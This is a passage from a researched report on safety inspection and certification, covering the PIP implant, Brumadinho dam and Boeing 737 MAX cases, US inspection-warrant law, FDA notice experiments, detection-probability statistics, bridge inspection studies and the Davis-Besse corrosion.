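About 30 per cent of plants submitted no audit in a typical year under either set of terms, so better auditing did not lead more plants to submit audits. The experiment also lasted only two years, and back-checkers might collude with auditors over a longer period. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. In their summary for policymakers, Duflo and colleagues report that the Gujarat government officially adopted the reforms in January 2015.

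### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company whose silicone breast implants went on sale in more than 60 countries. European law required a "notified body", a private certifier approved by a national government, to check the company's quality system and the design of its implants. Manufacturers could choose their notified body, and PIP chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which first approved its quality system in October 1997. From October 2002 PIP filled implants with a cheap, unapproved gel. French health inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and the company went into liquidation two weeks later.

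TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. One patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany for €40,000, arguing that the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to interpret the European directive, which it did in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*.

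The court held that a notified body has the power to visit unannounced, test devices and read business records, but no general duty to do so. But if there is evidence that a device may break the rules, the body must take all the steps necessary to find out whether the certificate should stand. The court held that certification exists to protect patients, but it left the question of when a careless certifier owes them damages to national law.

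Under this standard, a certifier has to look harder only once it has evidence of a problem, but a certifier that looks at very little is unlikely to find such evidence.

Van Leeuwen (2017) noted in *PIP Breast Implants, the EU's New Approach for Goods and Market Surveillance* that national courts had already reached different conclusions about what certifiers must check. The courts continued to disagree. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017, but in another PIP case in 2020 it accepted that a certifier could in principle be liable to patients.

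In France, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015. The country's highest civil court quashed that ruling and sent the case to Paris, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, and the Paris court held the company liable in May 2021. In February 2021, the Aix court had also ruled against the company in a separate case and ordered it to pay more than 13,000 claimants €3,000 each, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that TÜV Rheinland's lawyer pointed to a contrary ruling from Versailles in January 2021.

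The highest court, the Cour de cassation, settled the question of fault in May 2023. Its ruling, *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), relies on comparing PIP's purchases of approved gel with its implant production. In 2004 PIP bought no approved gel, yet it made about 20,000 implants that required it, as many as in the previous three years combined. PIP's staff had deleted purchases of the unapproved gel from the purchasing database, but they had not falsified the entries for the approved gel.

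TÜV Rheinland replied that matching purchases to production was complicated, because PIP bought many materials and kept stocks, and that a certifier would try it only if it already suspected something. The judges were not persuaded, since the auditors had checked the purchasing department and some had told criminal investigators that raw material supplies were one of the first things to verify. The Cour de cassation therefore treated the missing purchases as an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because the staff hid the unapproved gel only when they heard an audit was coming.

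But the court also quashed the award of damages. The Aix judges had held TÜV Rheinland responsible for implants sold from April 2001. That was before the fraud began and more than three years before the November 2004 audit, when its auditors should have noticed the fraud. The court sent that part of the case to Lyon.

In January 2026 a court in Toulon made the first final awards, of between €6,000 and €47,000, to 371 women. Their lawyer expects further decisions over the next two years, according to Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*.

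These awards came almost 16 years after inspectors found the gel. Liability has helped with compensation here, since PIP itself was insolvent, but such a distant and uncertain penalty deters a careless auditor much less than a back-check ten days later. The European Union has since replaced the directive with rules that took effect in 2021. They require notified bodies to visit unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples, but manufacturers still choose and pay these bodies.

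### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019 a dam at an iron-ore mine near Brumadinho, in Minas Gerais, Brazil, collapsed and killed 270 people. The mining company Vale owned the dam, which held tailings, the wet waste left from processing ore. Brazilian rules required owners to file declarations that their dams were stable. Vale had hired TÜV SÜD (a German group separate from TÜV Rheinland), whose Brazilian subsidiary signed declarations for this dam in June and September 2018.

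The subsidiary's engineers knew that the margin was thin. A dam's factor of safety is the strength of its material divided by the load on it, so a dam with a factor of 1 is on the point of failing. The calculated factor for liquefaction, in which waterlogged tailings suddenly lose their strength and flow, was 1.09. Experts whom Vale had consulted recommended at least 1.3, but the engineers adopted a lower minimum and declared the dam stable. One of the engineers had warned in a May 2018 email, which investigators later obtained, that the dam might not pass and that Vale would press them to sign anyway. Prosecutors allege that Vale had already dropped another firm, Tractebel, which was unwilling to certify the dam.

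If that is right, the engineers had adequate technical knowledge but the threshold was badly chosen. The regulator could have set the minimum itself and had an engineer not chosen by Vale repeat the calculation. A failed declaration could have led Vale to move its canteen and offices from directly below the dam, even though it would not have strengthened the dam immediately.

In February 2021 Vale agreed to pay 37.7 billion reais, about $7 billion, in a settlement with the state. State prosecutors had charged 16 people with homicide in January 2020, 11 from Vale and 5 from TÜV SÜD, but the case moved to the federal courts, and prosecutors had to file the charges again in 2023. A federal court dropped the case against Vale's former chief executive in March 2024. By January 2025, six years after the collapse, no court had convicted anyone. Victims' relatives and the municipality have also sued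 TÜV SÜD in Munich, where hearings began in September 2021. TÜV SÜD denies liability and argues that Vale, as the operator, was responsible for the dam.

### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that new aircraft designs meet American safety rules, but the law has long let it delegate much of this work to manufacturers' engineers. Under a system the FAA introduced in 2005, a manufacturer selects, manages and pays a unit of these delegates. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, its unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that supervised them had about 45 staff.

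Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, flight-control software that pushes the nose down. During development Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds and increased how far it could move the tail surface at each activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Several FAA officials who worked on the certification did not know about the change.

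The House transportation committee investigated and, in September 2020, blamed delegation among other causes. It cited Boeing's 2016 survey of its delegates, in which 39 per cent of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, a delay Boeing considered catastrophic, and that several delegates knew this but did not tell the FAA.

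However, the criminal case against Boeing concerned work that the FAA had not delegated. The Justice Department charged that two of the company's pilots had deceived the group of FAA employees who decide how much training airline pilots need. Government inspectors can therefore fail too, if they learn about a product only from the company that makes it.

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each new delegate individually and assign its own advisers to work with them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical systems such as MCAS, and they face penalties if their managers interfere with delegates. The act also limits what the FAA may delegate until it has reviewed a design's novel features and the assumptions about how pilots will react.

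The act left delegates on the company's payroll. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegates' unit had made it harder for managers to retaliate against them, but that managers could still do so through salaries and layoff rankings.

The FAA also took back a smaller task, the final check and certification of each aircraft before delivery, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it began to let Boeing issue these certificates again, in alternate weeks with FAA inspectors, to compare the results. Earlier that year it had renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years.

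Boeing avoided a criminal trial. In January 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines. Prosecutors said in May 2024 that it had broken the terms of that agreement. A federal judge dismissed the case in November 2025 at the government's request, after a new agreement worth about $1.1 billion. In 2022, a jury acquitted the only individual charged, a former chief technical pilot.

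### When regulators lack the expertise

Regulators can fairly reply that they often could not do the inspections themselves. The acting head of the FAA told the Senate in March 2019 that taking over all delegated tasks would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. Brazil's mining regulator had a few dozen inspectors for several hundred tailings dams. Even if regulators had more money, their engineers might fall behind those who still design aircraft.

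This is a good reason to use private inspectors, but not to let the inspected company choose them. In Gujarat, private firms did the audits under both sets of terms and independent colleges did the back-checks, so the regulator did not need more chemists on staff. Lack of expertise was not always the problem, either, since the PIP auditors only had to notice that an implant maker had bought no gel.

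The Gujarat reforms will be harder to copy where a second measurement is expensive or depends on judgement. Any competent laboratory can resample waste water, but few people outside Boeing could have repeated its analysis of MCAS. Random assignment also requires enough qualified inspectors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial and 34 in the second. Where only two or three bodies can do the work, as may be true of some tests of AI models, assigning them at random achieves little, and the scheme has to rely more on central payment and back-checks.

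When an inspector needs a long time to learn about a client, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning the inspector for several years instead of one. They also say that inspectors have more reason to protect their reputations in a market with few firms, but doubt that this is enough without regulatory oversight.

A regulator that relies on private inspectors still needs some experts of its own. They have to set the threshold, which nobody independent did at Brumadinho, and understand a back-check well enough to act when it contradicts the original report. This takes far fewer people than inspecting everything, but they need to be good enough to argue with the company's engineers, and the agency has to pay them accordingly.

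## Getting access: warrants, advance notice and records

Even a competent and independent inspector achieves little if the owner can refuse entry or clean up before the visit. An inspection law must therefore specify what the inspector may enter, see, copy and ask. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets OSHA inspectors enter a workplace at reasonable times, examine its machines and materials, and question employees in private. The law on drug factories also lets investigators from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspect production and quality records, but not prices or most sales figures.

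In the United States, these powers must comply with the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Police usually need a warrant from a judge to search a home. In a series of cases from 1967 to 2015, the Supreme Court decided when inspectors need one too.

### Inspection with a warrant

In November 1963 a San Francisco housing inspector on a routine visit heard that Roland Camara was living on the ground floor of a building whose permit did not allow it. Camara turned inspectors away three times because they had no warrant, and the city prosecuted him. In *Camara v. Municipal Court of the City and County of San Francisco* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the city could not punish him for refusing. The Court reasoned that without a warrant, an occupant cannot tell whether the law requires the inspection, how far it may go or whether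 the inspector has any authority.

The same ruling made inspection warrants easy to get. Police need evidence about the particular house they want to search, but that rule would have made routine inspections impossible, because inspectors look for faults that nobody yet suspects, such as bad wiring behind a wall. The justices instead let judges issue a warrant if the city has reasonable standards for choosing buildings, based on, for example, a building's type or the time since its last inspection.

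On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court extended the rule to businesses in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967). It reversed the conviction of an owner who had refused to let Seattle's fire department inspect a locked warehouse during a routine check of the city. The Court added that it was not questioning licensing schemes that require an inspection before a business opens or a product goes on sale. Under such a scheme, the government can withhold the licence from an owner who refuses the inspection.

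The law authorizing OSHA's inspections did not mention warrants. In September 1975, an OSHA inspector came to an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho that the agency had chosen through its normal selection process, not because of a complaint. The owner, Bill Barlow, refused to let him into the working area, and refused again the following January when OSHA presented a court order. In May 1978, a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* that OSHA could not inspect without a warrant, striking down that power.

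The government had argued that inspectors would lose the element of surprise. The majority replied that most owners would consent, and that OSHA could get a warrant without telling the owner. To get one, OSHA only had to show that it had chosen the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as how workers are spread across industries. Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Invalidates Warrantless Entry Under OSHA* (1978) warned that the decision also threatened the enforcement of environmental laws. The majority had tried to prevent this by saying that whether a law could allow inspections without a warrant would depend on that law's enforcement needs and privacy safeguards.

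### Inspection without a warrant

The U.S. Supreme Court had already recognised exceptions to the warrant requirement for liquor sellers in 1970 and gun dealers in 1972, reasoning that people who enter such closely regulated trades know inspectors will come. The next exception, for mines, came in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981). An MSHA inspector had gone to a Wisconsin stone quarry to check whether the company had corrected 25 violations. About an hour into the visit, the company's president, Douglas Dewey, stopped him because he had no warrant. The Court held that the inspector did not need one.

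The justices gave two main reasons. Mining is among the most dangerous industries, and operators with any warning could quickly hide hazards. The Mine Act also largely substituted for a warrant. It covers every mine, sets a minimum number of inspections and refers to published standards, so mine owners know that inspectors will come and what they will look for. Requiring a fixed number of visits therefore has a legal advantage over letting the agency choose which sites to inspect.

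The company also objected that quarries, unlike coal mines, had no long history of regulation. The justices answered that history can't be the only test, because then a new industry with enormous risks, such as nuclear power, could never be inspected without a warrant.

In November 1982 five police officers visited Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for his licence and his record of vehicles. He had neither. They searched the yard without a warrant, as a New York law allowed, and found stolen cars. The Supreme Court upheld the search in *New York v. Burger* (1987) and set out the test that courts still use for warrantless inspections of businesses. The business must belong to a closely regulated industry, and the government must have a substantial interest in regulating it and a need to inspect without warrants. The inspections must also follow rules that tell owners what to expect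 and limit the inspectors' discretion. The dissenters argued that the New York law did not really meet this last condition, because it did not say how often police could come or how they should choose a yard.

Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand. A hotel owner who refused could go to jail for six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down this rule 5–4 because owners could not have a neutral official review the demand before they faced punishment. The majority counted only four closely regulated industries in the Court's own cases: liquor, guns, mines and junkyards. Justice Scalia, dissenting, pointed out that lower courts had recognised many more, including pharmacies, nursing homes and rabbit dealers.

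Applying the *Burger* test to three of these laws shows why mines pass and ordinary workplaces do not:

| Condition | Mines | Ordinary workplaces | Hotel registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closely regulated industry | Yes, dangerous and subject to detailed rules | No, the law covers almost every business | No, hotels pose no clear and significant risk |
| Substantial public interest | Miners' lives | Workers' safety | Preventing crime |
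| Need to inspect without a warrant | Operators can hide hazards quickly | Most owners consent, and OSHA can get a warrant secretly | Police can demand the register in writing and guard it during a challenge |
| Limits on discretion | Every mine, a minimum number of visits, published standards | Officials choose which sites to visit | None on which hotels or how often |

Workers' safety is as strong an interest in a factory as in a mine, so the difference lies in the other three conditions. A legislature that wants inspections without warrants should write a law that covers one dangerous industry, lists the sites and sets a minimum number of visits. An agency with broader duties can work with warrants if it keeps a written plan for choosing sites and gets the warrant before the first visit when an owner might hide something. In Barlow's case, the government asked for a court order three months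 after the refusal, which would have been long enough to repair a machine guard or remove a drum of solvent.

### Advance notice

The Mine Act forbids anyone to give advance notice of an inspection, with a penalty of up to six months in prison. OSHA's law has the same penalty but lets the agency authorise exceptions. Because of the ban, MSHA inspectors sometimes make wasted trips to idle mines. The ban also can't prevent staff at the gate from phoning a warning underground once the inspector arrives, as happened at Upper Big Branch.

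Advance notice also has legitimate uses, such as making sure that the people and files needed to check a clinical trial are there. The FDA normally announces routine trial inspections but not those that follow a complaint, according to *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes*.

Finnish food inspections suggest how owners use advance notice. *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments* reports that 50.6 per cent of announced inspections ended in the top grade, A, compared with 37.8 per cent of unannounced ones. The share ending in a C, a poor grade, was 6.5 per cent for announced inspections and 16.2 per cent for unannounced ones. The gap was widest for things an owner can fix quickly. Poor grades for failing to display the last inspection report were 11.7 times as common in unannounced inspections, and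 poor grades for staff clothing were 7.8 times as common. Dairies, however, did slightly better in unannounced inspections. Inspectors may have made more surprise visits to places they already distrusted, which would exaggerate the difference, but that alone would not explain why the gap was so large for easy fixes.

The FDA long used both systems at once. It almost never warned American drug factories but told foreign ones up to 12 weeks ahead, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. Investigators abroad also relied on translators whom the factory supplied. Some companies even arranged the investigators' travel, which led to free hotel upgrades, golf and trips to the Taj Mahal, according to the McGraw Center's *Americans Need Generic Drugs. But Can They Trust Them?*

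### The trials in India and China

In January 2014 the FDA cut the notice for inspections in India to one business day or less. Newsweek (2019) reported that officials arranged travel through the American embassy because staff in the FDA's India office had leaked plans to the industry. The first target was a plant responsible for glass fragments in millions of tablets of a cholesterol drug.

The FDA stopped the experiment in August 2015. It told GAO that it lacked an adequate protocol or criteria for evaluating the experiment and needed to analyse the data so far. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Republicans Send Follow Up Letter to FDA Regarding Foreign Drug Inspection* claims instead that the FDA stopped because it saw surprise visits as an obstacle to closer collaboration with India. Both explanations could be true.

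It is unclear how much the short notice increased serious findings. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Republicans Press FDA Over Inadequate Inspection of Drug Manufacturing* describes the experiment as apparently successful at exposing widespread misconduct, but says the FDA chose sites where it already suspected significant problems. Those sites would have produced more serious findings than others regardless of notice.

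In *Indian pharma sector's regulatory violation instances fell 11% in '24*, Singh reports figures from an Indian industry association showing that 23 per cent of the FDA's inspections in India in 2014 ended in its most serious classification, "official action indicated", compared with 6 per cent worldwide. That fits the idea that surprise inspections find more problems, but the figures have the same weakness, because without data from before 2014 they can't show that anything changed.

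The choice of sites can change this percentage a great deal. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) reports that 30 per cent of all FDA drug inspections received the most serious classification in fiscal 2021, up from 13 per cent in fiscal 2019. The percentage rose, although the number of such findings did not, because the pandemic had stopped most routine visits and a larger share of the FDA's inspections were at sites it had reason to worry about.

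The FDA began a better trial in India and China in March 2022. It compares long-notice inspections, announced at least eight weeks ahead, with short-notice ones, announced 72 hours ahead or less and sometimes under an hour. The FDA plans to complete about 250 of each, but by May 2024 it had started only 110 short-notice inspections and 32 long-notice ones. If 13 per cent of long-notice inspections produced a serious finding and short notice doubled that rate, a trial with the numbers reached by May 2024 would more likely than not fail to distinguish the effect from chance. With 250 of each, it would detect the effect about 96 per cent of the time.

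Unannounced inspections proved practical, though they cost more because the FDA sent two investigators on each visit, for their safety, instead of the usual one. In the first phase in India, only two unannounced inspections could not go ahead as planned, one because the company had gone out of business. The investigators went to another factory the next day. A working drug factory is much less likely to be idle than a small gravel pit.

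In January 2025 the agency was still evaluating interim results, according to Pharma Manufacturing. On 6 May, without waiting for the full results, it announced that it would expand unannounced inspections of foreign factories that make food and medical products. The announcement came a day after President Trump signed an order to promote domestic drug production (Eglovitch and Mezher, 2025, *FDA to expand unannounced foreign inspections after Trump executive order*). The FDA said that it wanted foreign companies to receive the same level of oversight as American ones. That argument is reasonable even without trial results, since nobody has explained why foreign factories should get a warning that American ones do not.

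A shortage of investigators may limit the policy more than any legal obstacle. Investigators based in the United States may need months to get visas and arrange travel, so staff already in India and China are best placed to arrive at short notice. In June 2024, four of the seven investigator posts in India and seven of the nine in China were vacant.

### Records in place of a visit

Regulators can request records instead of visiting when they need to know whether a company did something that always leaves a record. In 2020 the FDA found that some hand sanitisers contained methanol, which is poisonous. It sent manufacturers about 700 requests for records to see whether they were testing for contaminants. It later sent about 170 more to makers of liquid medicines, after contaminated products abroad were associated with more than 300 deaths, mostly of young children. If a manufacturer cannot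 produce any test results, the FDA can establish that it has a serious problem without visiting the factory. When companies did not reply or replied inadequately, the FDA issued warning letters and import alerts, which allow officials to detain products at the border.

Records are much weaker evidence when the company may have tampered with them. In March 2013 an FDA investigator at a factory of the Indian company Wockhardt noticed torn data records in a waste area and asked a quality officer to retrieve them. The officer handed over about 20 papers, but none contained the entries the investigator had seen, according to a warning letter quoted in Redica's *Delay, Denial, or Limiting of Inspections Since 2008*. If the FDA had only requested records by email, the company would not have mentioned the torn ones.

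The FDA relied on documents far more than usual during the pandemic. In fiscal 2021 it conducted nearly 600 remote reviews of records to gather information that an inspection would normally provide. Officials told GAO that such a review takes about as long as an inspection, apart from travel, and reveals less. All ten current and former investigators GAO interviewed preferred to inspect in person except in limited circumstances.

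Video was not much better. The FDA made only nine video evaluations of drug factories in three years. The companies controlled the camera, and the law did not require them to take part. The FDA can take action if a company stops an investigator from photographing a machine during a visit, but it could do nothing if the company refused to point the camera at that machine during a video evaluation.

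Reports by other governments' inspectors are a better substitute, because a trained person with no stake in the company has seen the factory. In fiscal 2023, the FDA used almost 200 reports from European regulators on factories in their own countries instead of inspecting those factories itself. But a report has to be detailed enough. The FDA could not use a three-page report from one regulator outside this arrangement.

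Records are often most useful before an inspection, because they show the investigator where to look. But asking for them early also alerts the company that a visit may be coming. The FDA planned to test advance requests in fiscal 2025 on some foreign inspections that it would announce anyway.

### Trade secrets and refusals

Companies often object that an inspector will see valuable secrets. American law deals with this mainly by restricting what inspectors may disclose, not what they may see. A federal employee who unlawfully discloses a trade secret learned at work can be imprisoned for up to a year and must be dismissed. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government documents, exempts trade secrets. Putting whole categories of records off limits is riskier because nobody knows in advance which records will reveal a fault, as the purchasing records did in the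 PIP case.

A law that relies on private inspectors should state that they may enter a site, and should make them liable for revealing what they learn. The Clean Air Act left contractors' right of entry unclear. Around 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency sent contractors along with its own staff to inspect Stauffer Chemical plants, and the company refused to admit the contractors. One federal appeals court held that the act gave contractors no right of entry, and another held that it did.

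The consequences of refusing an inspection vary widely. An employer faces no penalty for demanding a warrant, which OSHA can then get from a judge, according to NOAA's *OSH Act and OSHA Standards*. Only an employer who defies the warrant risks punishment for contempt of court. At a mine, refusal is itself a violation that can bring a fine. MSHA may not force its way in, but it can ask a federal court to order the owner to admit its inspectors. At the hearing, the owner can ask the court to protect anything unusually private.

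Drug makers face the harshest consequences for obstructing an inspection. Since 2012 American law has treated a drug as adulterated, and so illegal to sell, if the factory's owner delays, limits or refuses an inspection. This gives the FDA leverage even in countries where it has no legal power to enter a building.

A fixed fine does little to deter a company that is hiding an expensive fault, because the company may prefer to pay it. Being barred from a market is a much stronger incentive to admit inspectors, because the loss grows with the size of the business. But a ban is harder to impose when people depend on the product. The FDA has sometimes let in drugs from factories under an import ban because the United States was short of those drugs.

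## Finding faults that do not show on the surface

An inspector with full access to a site can still miss a fault, by chance or because the inspection method cannot detect it. Deposits hid corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In San Bruno, California, a gas company relied on inaccurate records and on an assessment that could not find a bad weld. Volkswagen installed software that detected emissions tests, so its diesel cars met the limits in the laboratory but not on the road.

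### Measuring detection probability

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), a handbook on inspecting engines, airframes and vehicles, describes the standard way to measure detection probability. Engineers prepare metal specimens, some with cracks of known size and some without. Inspectors examine all of them without knowing which have cracks, and the engineers record each crack as a hit or a miss. They then fit a curve that relates the chance of a hit to the size of the crack. A common choice is:

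ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ ln(a)

Here a is the length of the crack, p is the probability that an inspection finds it, and b₀ and b₁ are the numbers that make the recorded hits and misses most likely. If the fitted curve gives a 50 per cent chance of finding a 2-millimetre crack and a 90 per cent chance of finding a 5-millimetre one, it also gives 16 per cent at 1 millimetre and 98 per cent at 10. Inspectors would therefore still miss about one in fifty of the 10-millimetre cracks.

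The usual benchmark, written a90/95, is the flaw size that inspectors find 90 per cent of the time, with 95 per cent confidence. The 95 per cent allows for luck in the trial used to calculate that size. If engineers repeated the trial many times, 95 per cent of the sizes they calculated would be larger than the size inspectors actually find 90 per cent of the time.

This allowance for luck makes a big difference when there are few specimens. If inspectors find nine out of ten cracks of the same size, their true detection probability could be as low as 61 per cent. If they find 29 out of 29, they meet the benchmark, because inspectors with a true rate of 90 per cent would have less than a 5 per cent chance of doing so. If they miss one, they would need to find 45 out of 46.

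The Department of Defense tells engineers to determine the largest crack that an inspection can miss, not the smallest it can find. An inspector who once spots a half-millimetre crack may have been lucky. A part returns to service with every crack the inspector missed, and the largest of them will usually break it first. An airline that calculated its inspection interval from the smallest crack anyone had found would therefore inspect too seldom.

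The handbook recommends at least 60 places with cracks for a hit-or-miss trial, and preferably 120, because cracks that everyone finds or everyone misses provide little information about the curve. It also recommends at least three times as many places without cracks, to stop inspectors from guessing and to let engineers count false alarms. An inspector who called every specimen cracked would have a detection probability of 100 per cent but would be useless. With an electronic instrument, engineers can choose how strong a signal counts as a crack. A lower threshold finds more cracks but also produces more false alarms.

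Results from a trial apply only to similar inspections, so the specimens should have the same shape, surface and type of crack as the real part. Engineers should pick inspectors at random instead of using the best one, and should keep them from becoming familiar with the specimens. Researchers can use this approach for anything in which they can plant realistic faults, including AI models.

Inspecting a few specimens many times is not a substitute for inspecting more specimens. The handbook compares it to asking five people to look at one apple to learn how many apples in a barrel are red. It adds that repeated inspections of a part in service give no further information about whether the part is fit to use. This is true only for cracks that the instrument cannot detect, since a second inspection may well find a crack that a tired inspector missed.

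### The 2001 study of bridge inspectors

American states have inspected highway bridges under national standards since 1971, mostly by eye. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) first tested the reliability of these inspections comprehensively about three decades later. In FHWA's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001), 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies carried out ten tasks at seven bridges. In six routine inspections, they rated the condition of the deck, the structure supporting it and the foundations from 0 to 9. In two in-depth inspections, they searched for individual defects at close range. In the other two tasks, they worked in teams and followed their own state's procedures.

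On one bridge, inspectors rated the same deck anywhere from 2 (critical condition) to 7 (only minor problems), while the researchers rated it 4. On average, each part of a bridge received four or five different ratings. Even if the most common rating for each part was always correct, 48 per cent of the individual ratings were wrong. Measured against the researchers' ratings, 58 per cent were wrong, although 89 per cent were within one point.

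Governments use bridge ratings to forecast spending and decide which repairs qualify for federal money, so a one-point error can be expensive even if it only means that the definitions of neighbouring ratings are too similar. Inspectors also tended to rate bad parts too high and good parts too low, which makes it harder to identify the bridges that need work first.

The results of the in-depth inspections were more worrying, because these inspections are supposed to find the defects that routine ones miss. Inspectors examined one steel bridge from a lift more than 15 metres above the ground. The researchers knew of seven places with signs of small weld cracks and three with bolt defects.

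| Defect | Correct findings | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Failing paint | 29 of 44 | 66% |
| General corrosion | 24 of 44 | 55% |
| Bolt defects, three places | 31 of 128 | 24% |
| Signs of weld cracks, seven places | 12 of 304 | 4% |

Seven inspectors between them made all 12 correct findings of weld cracks, and the other 37 found none. At this rate, it would take 58 independent inspections to have a 90 per cent chance of finding a given crack. With one inspection every two years, that would take more than a century.

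In practice, the inspections would not be independent. FHWA found that inspectors who reported few defects on one bridge tended to report few on another, so a state gains more by sending a different inspector than by sending the same one again. About 40 per cent of the inspectors gave many of the critical welds only a cursory look. Those who found cracks got closer to the welds, looked from more angles, were more comfortable with heights and inspected fewer bridges a year. These are only correlations among a handful of people, but someone who dislikes heights would plausibly spend less time looking at a weld from a lift.

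The 4 per cent figure is not a general detection probability for bridge cracks, because all seven places were on one bridge, the cracks were small, and the study did not measure how detection changed with crack size. On the other hand, observers were watching the inspectors, which would probably make most people more careful than usual.

FHWA recommended clearer ratings, better training in recognising defects and research into eyesight tests, which only two states reported using. Federal rules that took effect in 2005 made states adopt quality-control procedures and give inspectors refresher training. A 2022 revision came with rewritten rating descriptions and required special training for team leaders who inspect steel members whose failure could bring down a bridge. Neither the 2005 rules nor the 2022 revision required eyesight tests.

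FHWA had also asked for research on how large a defect had to be for inspectors to find it. Campbell, Snyder and colleagues (2019) did such research for Indiana's transport department in *Probability of detection study for visual inspection of steel bridges*, which they believed was the first statistically significant American study of its kind. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Steel Bridge Members* describes 30 hands-on inspections of full-size specimens with known fatigue cracks. The researchers fitted detection curves to the results.

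Visual inspection can still miss large cracks. In May 2021, engineers found a fracture through much of a main steel beam on the Interstate 40 bridge over the Mississippi at Memphis. Drone footage from 2019 showed the crack, but Arkansas's inspectors had not reported it. The state dismissed an inspector, and the bridge stayed closed for nearly three months.

### Davis-Besse and the corrosion under the deposits

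The cooling water in a reactor like Davis-Besse's contains boric acid, which absorbs neutrons to help control the nuclear reaction. Metal tubes called nozzles carry the control rods through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. If a nozzle cracks, water leaks onto the lid and evaporates, leaving boric acid behind. When damp, the acid quickly corrodes ordinary steel.

Engineers understood this danger. According to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the industry concluded in 1993 that severe corrosion was unlikely because someone would detect a leaking nozzle first, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agreed. But at Davis-Besse, joints above the lid had also been leaking, and staff assumed the boric acid came from them. The lid sat inside a steel structure with only small openings to look through, and the company kept putting off a plan to cut larger ones.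 When crews cleaned the lid during refuelling shutdowns, they left some of the deposits in place.

The deposits had also turned rusty. Boric acid is white, so the color suggested that steel was corroding. In 2000, plant staff showed the NRC's resident inspector an image of rust and boric acid on the lid, which GAO (2004) includes. Rust particles in the air were also clogging the radiation monitors' filters, which workers at times had to replace every other day.

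In August 2001, after dangerous cracks were found in nozzles at another plant, the NRC asked operators of the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year or justify a delay. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for the plant's next refuelling shutdown, in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant for inspection but accepted a compromise date. The shutdown began on 16 February 2002, according to the NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*.

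On 5 March, workers repairing a cracked nozzle found a cavity in the lid by chance. It had a surface area of 20 to 30 square inches and went through all 6.63 inches (17 centimetres) of the steel, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. Only a thin stainless-steel liner, not designed for the purpose, was holding in the reactor's high-pressure water. A later analysis for the NRC estimated that the liner could have burst after another 2 to 13 months of operation. The plant had emergency cooling for such a leak, but debris might have interfered with it.

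*Davis-Besse*, a statement by the anti-nuclear group Nuclear Information and Resource Service, condemned the NRC for dropping its order. The NRC's own inspector general found that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision. This was bad practice, but the extra weeks mattered less than the earlier failure to detect the corrosion, which had probably been under way for at least four years. Cleaning the whole lid in 1998 or 2000 would have given inspectors a good chance of finding it.

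Nobody was hurt, but the plant stayed closed for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $600 million, including replacement power. The NRC fined the company $5.45 million in 2005. In 2006, the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and admitted that employees had misled the NRC about earlier inspections. Juries later convicted two former employees of concealing information and acquitted a contractor.

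A task force made 51 recommendations to the NRC, and senior managers accepted all but two, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. In February 2003 the NRC ordered plants with this type of reactor to inspect the bare metal of the lid. It also required them to test the nozzles with ultrasound, electrical currents or dye, at intervals that depended on the risk of cracking. In 2010 ultrasonic tests at Davis-Besse found cracks in the nozzles of its replacement lid before the cracks caused serious corrosion.

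### San Bruno and the pipe that was not seamless

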